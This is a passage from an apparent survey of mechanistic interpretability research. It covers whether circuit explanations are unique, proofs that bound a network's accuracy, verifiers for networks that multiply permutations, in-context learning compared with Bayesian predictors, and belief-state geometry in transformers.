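Limiting the translations doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if only one candidate meets the chosen criteria. They found the 159 mappings described earlier by starting with an algorithm for exclusive-or and looking for it in the network. They also worked in the opposite direction, listing every part of the network that computes exclusive-or on its own, then working out which logic gates the neurons in each part could represent. They found 85 such circuits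 with an average of 536 valid readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

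These counts exaggerate the uncertainty about the algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. Exclusive-or also has only four input combinations, so it can't rule out many candidates. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 input pairs, each with a full list of logits, which should exclude far more. But a harder task doesn't remove the problem. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

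Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models, with conflicting results. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that extraction methods pick from a set of interchangeable circuits.

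Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, instead kept the task fixed and varied the analysis settings, using only ones from published work. In GPT-2 small, an older language model, half the pairs of circuits for indirect object identification shared 4 percent of their connections or less. These circuits weren't interchangeable, because their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. The two most common conclusions, that the behaviour arises mainly in early layers and that it arises mainly in late layers, contradicted each other. Different circuits may therefore reflect one mechanism or several, and researchers have to test whether they are interchangeable. This may also depend on the input, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

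### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If a network has many valid explanations, it may be easier to ask whether two networks share one. Sun and Toneva take this approach in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Their definition of equivalence, described earlier, compares the sets of networks that implement each interpretation. To allow for approximate matches, they measure how far an implementation of one interpretation can be from the nearest implementation of the other.

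Nobody can list every implementation, so the Congruity procedure uses a sample. For each of two networks, the researcher finds and changes components that don't affect the task, producing variants that should still run the same algorithm. The researcher then checks whether each network's hidden representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of representations are close if a linear transformation converts one into the other with little error. If the two networks share an algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a Congruity of 1. Congruity falls to 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

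Sun and Toneva first applied the procedure to transformers with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

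Sun and Toneva compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on indirect object identification. Average congruity was at least 0.73 within each family, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could have lowered the score between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

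In GPT-2, congruity between the tasks of predicting the next word and identifying parts of speech averaged 0.48. It was higher for predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar than on meaning.

To make the variants, a researcher must first identify the unimportant components, and doing so requires a circuit that may not be unique. The linear comparison can also miss real differences. It might not settle the coset dispute, for example, because a layer that tests cosets can contain the same matrix entries as a layer that multiplies matrices.

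### Useful without being unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own results. If an explanation lets someone predict and control a network, it may not matter that another explanation would work equally well. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Critics of distributed alignment search objected that its swaps can activate pathways that are normally dormant, and so misrepresent how the network works. Its defenders gave a similar pragmatic reply, that people can still use its explanations to predict and control behaviour.

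The reply works as long as the competing explanations give the same predictions for whatever someone wants to predict. A Clock and a fully corrected Pizza have nearly the same logits, so either formula is good enough for predicting an intact network's answers. But they give different predictions for the effect of deleting the second circles from the embedding, so predicting that effect requires knowing which explanation is right.

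The reply is also weaker when several people have to reach the same conclusion independently. Mahale proposes a standard for companies that must document how a high-risk AI system makes decisions under the European Union's AI Act. They could use an explanation as evidence only if a large majority of reasonable analyses produced it, and the lowest threshold he suggests is 80 percent. In his experiment, 41 percent of the analyses reached the most common conclusion. He tested only one small model on one task, but the standard would apply equally well to a claim that a network runs the Clock algorithm.

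### Rules for inferring a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has many ways to observe networks but no general rules for inferring mechanisms from observations. It proposes rules based on the history of neuroscience, where researchers made similar mistakes. Under these rules, researchers first ask how far a result depends on the method of measurement, and treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis. They then show that the network uses the information they found, determine what each component does with it, and work out how the components depend on one another. Finally, they check which parts of the explanation hold across different conditions, and revise earlier steps if necessary.

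The most relevant rule for the networks in this field is to distinguish whether a component affects the result (causal relevance) from what it does (causal role). In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The temporary silencing also disturbed downstream regions, so it didn't isolate what the silenced region does. Similarly, the deletions in the permutation networks show that the matrix of ab is relevant, but not how the network computed it. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the exact operation a component should perform, then predicting which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave alone.

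These rules are sensible, but they don't specify how strong the evidence must be. He, Wu and colleagues offer a way to decide that in advance. Before intervening on seven language models, they registered claims of the form "at most k attention heads are enough to carry the answer", along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They then kept testing until the evidence met a preset error limit. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims, and in 89 percent of these cases the number of interventions was within the predicted range. In a separate test, they estimated success rates from only 100 prompts and accepted whatever the estimates implied. With this method, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time. The registered claims are about which heads are sufficient, so confirming them shows that those heads are relevant but not what operation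 each one performs.

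## Turning the match into a proof about the network

Even a very good average fit doesn't guarantee that the formula matches the network on a particular input. Suppose a network trained on addition modulo 113 matches the Clock formula exactly for 99 percent of pairs and outputs the negative of the formula for the rest. R² would be 0.96, slightly above the 0.95 that Nanda and colleagues measured, but the network would give the right answer the lowest logit on the remaining 1 percent, about 128 pairs.

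### Margin against error

A guarantee has to compare the formula's margin on an input with the network's error on that input. Let e_c be the network's logit for candidate c minus the predicted one, and let r be the right answer. The network prefers r to c if

(ẑ_r − ẑ_c) + (e_r − e_c) > 0

where ẑ stands for the predicted logits. The first bracket is never smaller than the margin. If the margin is larger than the error in any difference between two logits, the network must therefore give the right answer. Per-input offsets cancel in e_r − e_c, so they don't matter here.

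With p = 7 and one frequency, the margin is 0.377, so the network must give the right answer if every logit is within 0.188 of its predicted value. But if the right answer's logit is 0.19 too low and its neighbour's is 0.19 too high, the neighbour's logit is higher, at 0.813 against 0.81. A network that made these two errors on all 49 inputs would always be wrong, yet R² would still be 0.98. With all three frequencies the margin is 3.5, and errors of up to 1.75 per logit can't change the answer.

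A researcher can find the largest error in a small network by running every input, but there is little point, because those runs already show which answers are right. The comparison becomes useful if the explanation lets the researcher bound the margin and the error with less computation.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to grade explanations. Their proofs combine a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and outputs a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. A program that always outputs 0 gives a valid but useless bound, called a vacuous bound. A program that runs the network on every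 input finds the exact accuracy but needs the most operations. A good explanation allows a program to get close to the true accuracy with far fewer operations.

Gross and colleagues tried turning the match into a proof for 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers have attention but no hidden layer of neurons. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whatever they attend to. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, but one proof uses the network's structure to show that checking only those with at most three distinct numbers is enough. Shorter proofs also rely on the attention pattern.

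| Proof | Average accuracy bound | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| Also use the attention pattern | 70.2% | 2.1 × 10⁶ |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 34.9% | 2.1 × 10⁶ |

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first and gives up less than five percentage points.

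The bounds fall because a proof effectively has to give everything the explanation leaves out its most damaging values, whereas an ordinary ablation sets those parts to zero or to their average. The last two rows of the table differ only in how they handle these worst cases. When two parts of the network depend on the same number, the cruder proof finds the worst case for each part separately, even if the two worst cases require different values of that number. The better proof first moves most of the shared dependence into one part, which doubles the bound.

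Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. The trend was clearest for one type of proof, where the fit accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound.

The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable pattern. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and the researchers could replace this product with a very simple one with little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

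### A verifier for permutation networks

Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to the dispute over networks that multiply permutations. Their verifier receives a network's weights and a description of the proposed explanation, and works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised model with the weights that the explanation prescribes.
2. Find a lower bound on the idealised model's margin for each pair of inputs.
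3. Find an upper bound on the error in any difference between the right answer's logit and another logit.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the error. Their share of all pairs is the accuracy bound.

A false explanation can't produce a bound that is too high, because the verifier measures the distance between the idealised model and the real network. Using the real network as its own idealised model doesn't help either, because the error would be zero but finding the margin would require running every input.

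Running every input means calculating 120 logits for each of the 14,400 pairs. To save work in the third step, the verifier bounds the errors of all the wrong answers for a pair at once:

error ≤ D·‖s‖ + W·‖s − s̃‖ + B

Here s and s̃ are the vectors of hidden values in the real network and the idealised model, and ‖s‖ is the length of s. D is the largest distance between the real and idealised output weights for any candidate, W is the length of the longest vector of idealised output weights, and B is the largest difference between the output biases (constants added to each candidate's logit). The right answer's error needs only one calculation per pair, so the verifier computes it exactly. The formula assumes all errors in the hidden layer point in the most harmful direction, which they rarely do.

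The second step takes little compute only if the idealised model has a symmetry that makes many pairs equivalent. Wu and colleagues found such a symmetry by working out how the neurons fit together.

### How ρ-sets join the two accounts

A ρ-set is a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only exchange with one another. The standard representation of S5 has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place. If a permutation sends place 2 to place 4, its matrix turns vector 2 into vector 4. (For permutations of four objects, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron.)

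Wu and colleagues found that the neurons measure how far these vectors extend in one fixed direction, which gives five measurements, h_1 to h_5. Each pair of places i and m has a neuron. If a sends place j to i, and b sends m to k, this neuron outputs ReLU(h_j − h_k).

This is the coset test described earlier, here for whether ab sends m to i. In the earlier example, the five values were 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The ρ-set account explains where such values come from and adds that all 25 neurons share the same five. Summing over these neurons gives, apart from a constant,

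logit of c = −Σ_k ReLU(h_π(k) − h_k), where π = a⁻¹cb⁻¹

For the right answer, π leaves every place where it is, and the logit is 0. If the five values are all different, any other π moves some place to a higher value, so every wrong answer has a negative logit. The earlier example used a second neuron with reversed signs for each test, but it isn't needed. Rearranging the five values doesn't change their total, so the rises add up to the same amount as the falls, and counting only the rises halves every logit without changing their order.

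The logits depend on a, b and c only through π, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs. The verifier can therefore find it by running the idealised model on a single pair.

Chughtai and colleagues had found that each neuron uses a single representation, and Stander and colleagues that each neuron is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues connect these accounts by proving that a neuron's weights for one input have both properties exactly when they come from a ρ-set in this way. But the two properties don't determine how different neurons fit together, so neither earlier account fully explains how the network reaches its answer. In the combined account, the network never has to multiply two matrices for the standard representation.

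It also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. The standard representation and its product with the sign representation both use 4×4 matrices, yet Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard one much more often. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the smallest for the product has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100.

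### Results, and what a failed bound means

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. For 45 of them, the verifier based on ρ-sets proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. These times don't include finding the explanation, which the verifier is given. The advantage should grow with the size of the group, because the computation needed to run every input rises with the cube of the number of elements, while the verifier's rises only with the square.

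A verifier based on the coset account proved nothing about any network. For one network that the researchers show in detail, the ρ-set verifier gave a bound of 100 percent and the coset verifier gave 0 percent. The coset verifier's idealised model did have positive margins, but the error bounds were much larger than those margins. The coset account doesn't include the output biases, which are large in these networks, so the researchers also trained networks without them, but the coset verifier proved nothing about those either.

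The ρ-set bounds were close to either 100 percent or zero, with an average of 50.4 percent. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of the networks did depart from the explanation. In some, the neurons didn't all measure the vectors in the same direction. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. Excluding the 45 networks with either problem raises the average bound to 91.7 percent.

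A high bound is stronger evidence than a good fit to the logits. The bound is high only if the network's hidden values and output weights are close to those of the idealised model, so the match covers the steps of the calculation as well as its result. If the bound is 95 percent, the proof doesn't cover the other 5 percent of inputs, but the network may still get them right.

A failed bound is harder to interpret. The explanation could be false, or true but incomplete, or the proof could assume worst cases that never occur. Wu and colleagues say that some of their own assumptions in the coset verifier may have been stronger than necessary. All the networks they examined do have neurons that are constant on cosets, so the bound of 0 percent means only that this observation wasn't enough to prove accuracy with this verifier. Gross and colleagues doubled a bound by handling worst cases better,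 without changing the network or the explanation. A researcher should therefore look for a specific way the network departs from an explanation before rejecting it because its bound failed.

### The hidden layer as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues tried to prove something about just the hidden layer of their constant-attention transformer for addition modulo 59. Earlier researchers had run every input and confirmed that this layer turns waves in (a+b)/2 into waves in a+b, but they had not explained why it does so for all inputs.

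As mentioned earlier, Yip and colleagues treat the sum over the neurons of one frequency as an approximation of an integral, with one rectangle for each neuron. Leaving aside the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the integral for the full ReLU is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

with φ running over a full turn. The width of each rectangle is the neuron's strength, and the height is the value of the function at the neuron's phase, φ_i. The more evenly the rectangles cover the circle, the closer their total area is to the integral.

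To bound the error, the researchers split the ReLU into its linear and absolute-value parts, as in their comparison of the Clock and Pizza formulas, and considered only the absolute-value part. The slope of the resulting function never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from φ_i, the top of the rectangle can differ from the curve by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum differences bounds the total error. The researchers then added an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly twice the input phases. The calculation doesn't involve a, b or c, so a single pass over the neurons covers all 205,379 logits.

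The next table gives the errors as a fraction of the integral's average size.

| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are at least ten times the actual errors. They treat every gap or overlap between rectangles as a separate error, although an overlap partly cancels a gap next to it. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

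The paper counts a bound below 1 as non-vacuous, but a bound must be much smaller than that to guarantee the right answer. Suppose the two inputs are equal and the four waves are equally strong. The margin is then about 2.1 times the amplitude of one wave. On the same scale, the proved bounds allow an error of 1.4 in each logit, and so up to 2.8 in the difference between two logits. That exceeds the margin, so the bounds are too loose for a guarantee even before the linear part is included. The actual errors in the table correspond to a difference of only about 0.2. The proof therefore supports the explanation of the hidden layer, but it doesn't establish the network's accuracy.

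### Why one network is not enough

Yip and colleagues developed their explanation on one network, then trained 150 more with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151, the strongest frequency in each neuron's input was also the strongest in its output, as the explanation requires. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions.

The researchers then applied stricter checks to the 100 networks that fitted. In 78 of them, the output phases closely followed twice the input phases at every key frequency. In 54, the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. So at most 54 of the 151 networks, or 36 percent, passed all three checks. The approximation itself was more robust than this suggests, since the actual errors were below 0.1 for 295 of the 358 key frequencies in the 100 networks. But this count leaves out the 51 networks that had failed the first check.

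If two thirds of networks follow a pattern, a researcher who studies one network will probably find the pattern but can't tell how common the exceptions are. Even with three networks chosen at random, all three would fit about 29 percent of the time. For the permutation networks of Wu and colleagues, studying a single network would have been even more misleading, because the explanation would have seemed either almost completely proved or not supported at all. To support a claim about what training produces, a researcher therefore needs to train networks from many seeds and should report how many failed each check.

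### How far the proofs have scaled

These proofs concern networks with one layer of attention or one hidden layer, and researchers had to design each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a tool trained to describe the activity in many layers of a network as a combination of a few learned features. In principle, the method could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its network.

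The paper tests parts of this procedure on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bound is useful within a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. At each layer, the proof multiplies the previous layer's error bound by the most that the current layer could stretch any difference, then adds the current layer's own error. If each of ten layers could double an error, the bound would grow about a thousandfold, even if the real errors mostly cancelled.

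Much of the error within a layer arises because several features affect the same neuron, but the proof treats each neuron as if it responded only to its strongest feature. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30 percent of a neuron's total feature input. The researchers raised this to 60 percent by penalising the other features during training, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activity almost as well. This makes the model easier to describe one feature at a time, but the researchers still don't expect useful bounds for a whole model without better ways of breaking down the error.

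Another approach is to change the network to suit the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists a forthcoming study by Jaburi and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations. The proof would then apply to the altered network, so it would reveal less about what the original had learned.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between a network's parts, even those nobody has reason to expect. ARC prefers estimates that assume the parts don't interact in special ways until someone finds evidence that they do. For the transformers that find the largest of several numbers, such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the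 proofs did. But the estimate can be too high, so it gives no guarantee about any input.

Even estimates are difficult for very small networks. *AlgZoo* is ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, and the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have also worked hard on a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. They identified what several of its neurons do and used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But they could match only a few neurons between the two networks, so the handmade one can't serve as an idealised model of the trained one. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing random inputs.

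*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average loss of wide networks whose weights are still random, without running them on any inputs. The method is substantially more efficient than sampling, but the result doesn't cover trained networks.

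## Applying the test to language models and in-context learning

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token prompts. Researchers can compare its logits with a formula's predictions on only a sample of them, and the measured agreement depends on which prompts the sample includes. The proposed formula is also usually approximate, so researchers need to compare its fit with that of alternative formulas. Most researchers have therefore chosen tasks for which they can still calculate the ideal answer.

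### Comparing a network with statistical methods

In-context learning is a network's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In a common test, the prompt contains pairs (x_1, y_1) to (x_n, y_n), followed by a new x for which the network must predict y. Each y equals w·x plus noise, where w is a hidden list of numbers that changes from prompt to prompt.

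Several standard methods solve this task, and each one supplies a predicted output:

- Least squares chooses the w that minimises Σ(y_i − w·x_i)².
- Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖², which pulls the estimate towards zero.
- Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and takes steps in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.
- A Bayesian predictor averages over all possible w, weighted by how probable the examples make each one. If w and the noise follow normal distributions centred on zero, with equal variance for every entry of w, this is ridge regression with a particular λ.

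Two groups made this comparison in 2022. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek and colleagues measured the squared difference between a transformer's predictions and those of each method. Which method came closest depended on the transformer's depth and the amount of noise, and large transformers approached the Bayesian predictor. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights that make a simplified attention layer perform one step of gradient descent. They found that trained layers closely matched this construction in their predictions and in how those predictions changed with the new x.

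### Prompts on which the candidates disagree

These methods can give identical predictions on a badly chosen set of prompts. Suppose x is a single number, y = wx without noise, and every prompt has ten examples with x equal to 1 or −1. Least squares estimates w as Σx_i·y_i / Σx_i², where the denominator is always 10. One step of gradient descent gives η·Σx_i·y_i, where η is the step size. If η is 0.1, the two estimates are the same for every such prompt, so testing more of these prompts can't distinguish the methods. If every x is doubled, the predictions differ, because least squares still gives w but the gradient step gives 4w.

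Distinguishing ridge regression from least squares requires a different kind of prompt. With λ = 0.1 and the original ten examples, the ridge estimate is only 1 percent below the least-squares estimate, but with one example at x = 0.1, it is 91 percent below. As with interventions, the researcher should therefore calculate each algorithm's predictions first, then pick prompts where they differ by more than the network's typical error.

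Such prompts may be unlike anything in the training data, and a network can behave differently on them. A mismatch on unusual prompts limits where the method describes the network, but it does not show that the description is wrong for ordinary prompts.

### Memorising and generalising predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with two Bayesian predictors. Each transformer trained on a fixed number of tasks, D, drawn from a wider distribution. The memorising predictor, M, assumes every prompt comes from one of those D tasks. The generalising predictor, G, assumes a prompt could come from any task in the wider distribution.

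In one of their three settings, each task is an urn with its own mix of balls, and the transformer predicts the next ball from those already drawn. Suppose there are two colours and only two training urns, one 30 percent red and one 70 percent red. If G gives all mixes equal prior probability, its probability that the next ball is red after n draws is (number of reds + 1)/(n + 2).

| Ten draws | Probability of red, M | Probability of red, G |
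|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 5 blue | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 red, 3 blue | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 red | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The predictors disagree most when all ten balls have the same colour. Fewer than 3 percent of prompts from these urns meet this condition, so a random sample would contain few of the most informative prompts.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured distance with a symmetrised KL divergence, which treats both sets of probabilities alike, or with Euclidean distance, depending on the setting. They then calculated a relative distance for the transformer h:

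relative distance = (r + 1)/2, where r = (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)

The measure is 0 if the transformer's outputs equal G's and 1 if they equal M's. A value of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the outputs could be halfway between the two predictors' or far from both by the same amount. The paper also reports the absolute distances, which distinguish these cases. The measure becomes unreliable when M and G nearly agree, because it divides by the distance between them.

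Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like M, and those trained on many behaved like G. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first resembled G and then moved towards M as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled this as a weighted average:

predicted output = σ(η)·M + (1 − σ(η))·G, with η = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK

Here σ converts η to a weight between 0 and 1, and N is the number of training steps. ΔL is M's advantage in loss on the training tasks. ΔK is a penalty for M's greater complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data for each predictor, and the exponent β controls the strength of this penalty. The model predicted the transformers' outputs well with only α, β and γ to fit across 11 training runs. Over many such sets of runs, the mean R² was 0.97 for linear regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for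 urns. These figures are not comparable with one another, and a rank correlation can be high when predictions are in the right order but on the wrong scale.

The model also implies that the switch from G to M takes disproportionately longer as the number of tasks grows. The transformers largely followed this pattern, which is better evidence for the model than the fit because nobody had adjusted the model to produce it. But all of these comparisons use outputs, and an average of M and G can describe a transformer's outputs well even if the transformer doesn't contain two separate predictors.

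Some tasks need more candidate algorithms, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares the losses of four Bayesian predictors as the number of tasks and the length of the sequences change. The loss of one memorising predictor rises with the number of tasks until it crosses that of a generalising predictor. At the crossing, the two predictors have the same loss but make different predictions, so comparing only losses would not show which one a transformer resembled.

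### Beliefs as points in a triangle

For some sequences, the ideal predictor also implies a shape that researchers can look for inside the network. A hidden Markov model generates tokens from a state that nobody observes. The state changes at random, and each token gives a clue about it. The best possible predictor keeps a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T^(x) holds the probabilities of moving between states while emitting token x, the new belief is

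η′ = η·T^(x) / (η·T^(x)·**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The Mess3 process has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. The new state then emits its own token with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. If the states start out equally likely, their probabilities after an A are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second A changes them to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a B changes them to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Each set of probabilities, called a belief, is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. Because every token maps the whole triangle into a smaller region of itself, the beliefs reached after long sequences form a fractal.

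In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for this fractal in a transformer trained on Mess3. The residual stream is a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. They used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the exact beliefs. The fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. It emerged gradually during training, and still appeared when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

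However, the next-token probabilities for Mess3 determine the belief, so any network that predicts well carries the belief in its outputs, though not necessarily in a form that linear regression can read. Shai and colleagues also studied a process whose 36 possible beliefs often share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, compared with 31 percent for distances between next-token probabilities. Finding this match required combining activations from all layers, since no single layer contained the full geometry. Comparing logits would have missed the match. Shai and colleagues note that they tested whether the beliefs were present, not whether the transformer computes them by Bayesian updating.

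*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the steps. The exact update is recursive, but an attention layer processes all earlier tokens at once. The paper proposed that the layer starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token. After A and B, this gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13) instead of the exact (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). In a one-layer transformer, the activations after attention formed the fractal that this approximation predicts, and only the final activations formed the exact one. The match after attention was close when each state emitted its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and weaker outside that range.

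The approximation also predicts that a token's influence shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each step back in the example. If the states change often enough, this factor becomes negative, but attention weights can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a transformer with one attention head performed worse in this case and formed an incomplete geometry. Adding a second head fixed both problems.

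### Rival geometries

Two later studies compared the predicted geometry with an alternative. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, used processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. One of them has a compact description as measurements on a single quantum bit, and another needs a more general theory. The networks are ordinary software, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the beliefs. Angles between beliefs in the compact description matched those in the activations with an R² of at least 0.99. For a classical approximation that uses only the last three tokens, R² was between 0.36 and 0.56. Untrained networks also fitted poorly. However, the classical approximation is a fairly weak alternative because it predicts less accurately than the compact description, and a well-trained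 network would differ from it for that reason alone.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares two possible representations that predict equally well. The researchers ran five independent processes in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens. A transformer could track one joint belief in 242 dimensions or five separate beliefs in a total of 10. Explaining 95 percent of the variance takes 135 dimensions for the joint version and 10 for the separate version, and it took 11 for the trained transformer.

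The main transformer had only 120 dimensions, too few to represent the joint version. The result is convincing because it also held with 480 dimensions. When Shai and colleagues randomly replaced some tokens, separate beliefs were no longer enough for the best predictions. The transformers still used about 10 dimensions early in training, and with enough noise they later used more.

### Reading a belief and using it

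These comparisons all use internal activations, where a good fit can come from information that the network never uses. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained transformers on processes with four hidden states and read the exact beliefs from their activations with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. Untrained transformers did about as well, and so did a regression on just the last four tokens. Riechers and colleagues' untrained networks did much worse on their processes. The results may differ because recent tokens nearly determine the beliefs in X's processes, and even random weights preserve some information about recent tokens. A researcher should therefore pick processes in which distant tokens matter, and report results for both the untrained network and the regression on recent tokens.

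Interventions gave clearer results. X replaced an activation with the average activation for a chosen hidden state. When the tokens were informative about the state, the KL divergence from the ideal output for that state fell from 0.785 to 0.323. Using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran a similar test on the original Mess3 transformer of Shai and colleagues. They used three methods to find directions that represent the belief, moved the activations along them, and checked whether the output changed to match the new belief. Distributed alignment search, described earlier, selects directions by their effect on the output.

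| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Output error after intervention | Variance along the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

Ordinary regression decoded the beliefs most accurately, but its directions had almost no influence on the output. In each principal direction, it assigns a weight equal to the covariance with the belief divided by the variance of the activations. If the activations hardly vary in a direction, even a small covariance produces a very large weight. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a constant, the penalty, to the denominator. The transformer uses its beliefs, but not along the directions that fit them best. Ridge regression doesn't make the interventions unnecessary, because the penalty has to be chosen correctly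 and Emneby and colleagues chose it by running them.

Moving activations along a straight line can also be the wrong intervention. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had the language model Llama-3.2 infer the parameters of a normal distribution from samples in the prompt. The activations representing its beliefs lay on curved surfaces. Standard linear interventions moved the activations off these surfaces and changed other properties, while methods that followed the curve avoided this.

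### Hidden states in ordinary text

Nobody knows the hidden states behind English text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one to generated text. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone and compared its activations with the exact beliefs about the direction.

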